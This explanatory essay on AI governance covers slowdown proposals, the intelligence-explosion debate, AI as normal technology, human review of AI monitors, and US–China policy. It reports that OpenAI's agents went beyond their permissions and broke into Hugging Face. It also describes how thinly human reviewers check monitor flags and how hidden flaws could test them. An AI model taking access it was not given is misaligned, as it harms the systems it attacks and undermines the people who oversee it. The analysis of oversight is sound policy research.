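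Releases are much easier to observe than research, but they are a poor measure of whether development has slowed. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, but suggested that research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but the companies could still use the withheld models to build better ones.

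Verification between countries is harder still, because they are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work in their laboratories. Governments could count chips and monitor large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

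A limit on the size of training runs would also weaken over time. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, then after three years a developer could reach the same capability with 1/27 of the computing power. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller data centres, unless the agreement also slowed algorithm research, which needs less equipment and is easier to hide. A short halt would therefore be easier to verify than a long one.

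### The case against slowing down

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought laws forbidding such advances would merely ensure that "someone else will get them first".

The argument works well against a law in one country but less well against an agreement between the few countries that can build leading models. It is especially weak if those countries believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, because winning the race would then bring no advantage. The 2026 pauses also show that companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage, though nobody has tested whether they would do so for years. Smith is less pessimistic than Vinge and thinks people could arrange a slowdown if they were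 frightened enough.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also writes that Xi Jinping described the call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each side therefore suspects that slowing down would help the other.

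Amodei shares part of Trump's concern. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against the copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the Americans slow down and Chinese developers keep their pace, each month of delay shortens that lead by a month. At half speed, a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years. The "extra year or two" he hopes for would use up the entire lead or more, unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. His second step therefore can't safely provide that much time without help from the third or from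 those controls.

The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because followers progress partly by learning from leaders and might slow down if the leaders do. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push far beyond today's best models. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, because if Amodei wouldn't, competition with China isn't his real objection.

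Amodei's other reasons are that AI can be safe and that delay harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI cures diseases sooner, any slowdown will mean the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived. This is a serious reason to keep a pause short and use the time well. It is a stronger reason for people who don't expect an intelligence explosion, because they see less danger for the delay to prevent.

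Other critics object to who would control the pace. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said companies should police themselves without a cartel. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, argued in 2025 that safe development happens in the open, and rejected the idea that AI is too frightening for more than a few companies to build. Openness lets more people find flaws, but a waiting period can't be enforced once a model is available for anyone to download.

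Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries instead that established companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. He also thinks Amodei says too little about how to control the officials who would enforce the rules, since a government that can stop dangerous training runs could also stop runs for political reasons.

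## What do short timelines assume about governance?

People who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028 usually want governments to act before then and focus on the few companies that build the most capable models. The dates alone don't justify that advice, which also assumes that a model's capability is what makes it dangerous, that those companies are the right place to intervene, and that they will report honestly on themselves. Governments would also have to move quickly despite the rivalry between the United States and China.

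### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent case for urgent action in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the working paper from which Li and colleagues took their value of r. The paper's 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

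They don't claim that an explosion is certain. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on whether slow steps such as long training runs would hold progress back. Their argument is that ordinary policymaking would be too slow if an explosion did begin, so governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. They propose three priorities:

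1. Find out what is happening inside the companies. Developers would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, how they supervise research agents and what goes wrong. Independent inspectors might also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
2. Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, limit how much capability may rise in a given period, or prepare to pause particular research work in a data centre. They could also negotiate agreements with other countries and pay for research on how to verify them.
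3. Prepare society to adapt. This includes emergency plans, medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and safeguards that keep officials within the law when they use AI.

Some of these priorities depend more on a short timeline than others. Gathering better information takes few resources and would be useful even if no intelligence explosion came, partly because it would show that none was coming. Powers to slow development are harder to justify on uncertain evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

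### Does danger come from capability?

Chan and colleagues think the danger from an AI model depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on how capable the model is. A simple version of the case for urgency considers only capability. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up attack and defence equally. In biology, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

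Luuk goes further and proposes that governments restrict what AI systems can do and know instead of how intelligent they are. In his account, a fast catastrophe requires four conditions: a superintelligent agent exists, it has or quickly acquires the knowledge it needs, it then turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and someone, or the agent itself, misuses that control. Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. If each condition had an even chance of holding and the chances were independent, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a very intelligent system would also be better at finding knowledge and gaining access.

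A developer can restrict an agent's control by giving it only the permissions its task requires and making dangerous actions depend on someone else's approval. It can restrict the agent's knowledge by denying it access to secrets. Luuk also wants designers to "put physics in the loop", so that an agent can't make much progress without slow physical steps. In his simulation, even an agent that always chose the best available experiment needed 902 units of time in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took a hundred times as long.

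These restrictions are worth having on any timeline, but they are a poor substitute for rules about capability. Luuk uses "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. An AI system that needed a year of experiments would not count as fast, but most legislation takes longer than that. The restrictions are also weakest in digital work such as AI research, and agents don't always stay within the permissions people give them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

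### AI as a normal technology

The fullest alternative to the urgent view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, ones that transformed society over decades while people and institutions kept control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations start to use those products and change how they work. Electric power took about forty years to bring large gains to American factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. AI methods could improve very quickly without speeding up adoption. Adoption is slower still where mistakes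 are dangerous, as in medicine, because users want proof that a system works and regulators demand it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think much of the control over AI comes from how people deploy it. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and bank checks can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defences there. Companies that use AI can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, as they do with other machinery.

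They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through better cybersecurity, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose restrictions on who may develop AI or release models openly. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and make society dependent on a few companies, whose mistakes then affect everyone.

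The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, and they have few customers or regulators to persuade first. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted in November 2026, and caution about AI in hospitals, for example, doesn't slow that use. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

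The argument is much stronger when applied to what would happen afterwards. A laboratory full of brilliant systems would still have to run clinical trials and build factories. Chan and colleagues accept this, and say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. The remaining dispute is whether such AI could do great harm without anyone adopting it, by taking access that nobody gave it. The July attack is evidence that it could do so on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had isolated its agents badly, and that the attack therefore supports their emphasis on control.

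The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several members of the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived, but that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also supported transparency and outside audits, and said governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. That is close to the first priority in the September 2026 paper, so people can act on it without first settling the timeline.

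Their disagreement over restrictions is harder to resolve. Resilience works well against small, repeated harms because people can learn from each one. It offers much less protection if people can't recover from the first serious failure. Restrictions might prevent that failure, but if the danger is decades away, they reduce competition and concentrate power for years with very little benefit.

### Are a few companies the right place to act?

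Rules for a handful of companies would probably cover most of the places where a software explosion could start, because running millions of automated AI researchers would take a leading developer's chips. Someone who downloaded the same model could run only as many copies as their own chips allowed.

Misuse is different because one copy of a model may be enough. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that found openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. A filter at a leading company may therefore delay misuse by only about four months, until people can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Society needs other defences by then, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

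Lawmakers also have to decide which companies to cover. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but as algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models without reaching it. Chan and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on a system's ability to do AI research. This would track the danger better, but that ability would be much harder to measure.

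### Concentrated power and present harms

Some critics think urgent warnings about superintelligence are themselves harmful. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) draws on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, and Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". He argues that the warnings distract people from unemployment, biased algorithms, surveillance and the power of a few companies over computing. He also argues that they help those companies present themselves as the only ones competent to keep AI safe, and so escape competition and privacy law. In his view, the public then comes to accept present harms as necessary to prevent a future disaster.

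Some of his evidence is outdated or weak. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and nobody has yet observed a runaway. But he also saw no sign of AI speeding up its own development, and METR has since found one at Anthropic. His chart of diminishing returns shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, so the chart is weak evidence that progress is slowing.

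The claim about distraction is also hard to establish. Both kinds of worry received attention in American politics in 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November, and the new Congress will probably take up workers' welfare and civil rights along with the safety of the most advanced models. Where protections against present harms did weaken, concern about superintelligence was not the obvious cause. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says drops many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the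 original act.

El Louadi's argument about power is more convincing. A government that believes it has only a year may give officials emergency powers, or companies exemptions, that people would not accept in calmer times.

Advocates of short timelines reply that they call for urgency partly because fast progress makes concentrated power more dangerous. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that rapid progress would bring many challenges besides alignment. Forethought's summary of the paper lists a takeover by people among them. Chan and colleagues point out that courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain a powerful actor only while it can't vastly out-think them. They propose giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help detect and contest abuses, and using AI to strengthen the checks between branches of government.

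This answers the accusation that they ignore the problem, but it doesn't make the powers they propose safe. Rules that apply equally to every developer above a threshold and emergency orders that expire unless a legislature renews them would both be harder to abuse than a minister's discretion.

### Will companies report honestly?

Companies have disclosed a good deal of embarrassing information, including cases of agents breaking into other organisations, but outsiders lack information they can compare or check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) found that each company chooses what to publish and when, and uses its own measures. Pistillo and his co-authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. Apollo might therefore gain work from stricter reporting rules.

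They use "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. It has three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. They think the handoff of the work itself is nearly complete. For review, they calculate from Anthropic's figures that AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, people read about one record in every one to two million.

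The fraction alone doesn't show that oversight is failing. Banks also check only a tiny share of card payments by hand. The important measure is how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the people, and neither company has published a test of that. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review and the summaries that feed it.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest hiding deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many go undetected. American airport security runs similar tests by projecting images of weapons onto the screens of baggage scanners. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors miss 20, and the people who examine the other 180 wrongly dismiss 36. The company could truthfully say that its monitors catch 90 per cent of flaws, although its whole system catches only 72 per cent.

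They would also measure how long people take to stop a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Reporting only the monitor's speed would leave out most of the delay. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, the review would take almost two years.

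Decision-making is the least automated part of AI development. People still choose the overall direction of research and approve large training runs and releases. The summary of the Apollo report treats the 26 per cent of work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic as a sign that AI is taking over safety and deployment decisions. This goes too far, because people still supervise that work and approve the results.

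A company can mislead people without saying anything false, as Anthropic did when its public risk report left out how close it thought it was to doubling its pace. Outside assessors don't always solve this. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, that check was dropped partway through the investigation. Voluntary reporting is therefore a weak basis for any policy that depends on noticing an intelligence explosion early. Current laws do little to help. Chan and colleagues find that the reporting they require either doesn't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or doesn't specify what companies must measure.

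### Can governments act in time?

The table lists the dates of the main rules and agreements alongside the dates when forecasters and companies expect automated AI research. The New York date comes from Mondaq, a legal news site, and the dates for the European Union's high-risk duties come from *The National Law Review*.

| Date | Rule or agreement | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | The EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models | – |
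| September 2026 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord | – |
| November 2026 | The US–China dialogue is due to meet | – |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | – |
| During 2027 | – | AI that can take over all parts of AI research (AI Futures Project, above 50%) |
| December 2027 | First EU duties for high-risk uses | – |
| 2028 | Illinois requires audits | – |
| March 2028 | – | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) |
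| Mid-2028 | – | AI that completes research projects lasting months (extrapolation in Chan and colleagues) |
| August 2028 | Remaining EU high-risk duties | – |

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will take over AI research before most of the later rules apply. But if AGI arrives around 2050, as the typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicts, governments have more than twenty years to correct their first attempts at regulation.

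What the rules require matters more than when they take effect. The EU's high-risk duties mainly concern the use of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so bringing them forward would hardly affect an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and New York's law are more relevant because they require the largest developers to assess and manage severe risks, but neither limits how fast a company may automate its research.

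The White House accord covers the right companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. But the accord has no legal force, so a company under pressure could break its promises when they matter most.

A federal law may follow, though probably not quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. President Trump can still veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Pistillo and colleagues say it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, the kind of power governments need to have before a crisis.

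The bill would also stop states from giving AI developers new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to stay in force. The technology industry prefers a single national standard because companies find it expensive to follow different rules in different states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, that length would grow about 500-fold in three years.

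Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November, 18 days later, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. It could do so because export controls already existed. No comparable power exists over a company that automates its own research too quickly, which is a good argument for creating one early and specifying what would trigger its use.

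### How much does China limit?

The rivalry with China limits some policies much more than others. A long slowdown probably needs China's agreement or effective limits on its access to chips, but reporting rules, inspectors and better cybersecurity need neither. A company can tell its own government how much of its research is done by AI without revealing anything to China, if the government keeps the information secure.

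The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would set up a dialogue that would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two texts are almost identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob controle humano’* reports that officials had not yet settled the details of the channel when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

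After that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition over AI would not affect this. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements include the agreement. It also concerns the use of weapons, not the pace of AI research.

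The United States and China remain far apart on regulation. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough and that China had threatened to retaliate against the new chip restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

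An incident channel could still help if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because a quick explanation might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But it would help only if the company responsible knew what its agents were doing, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.
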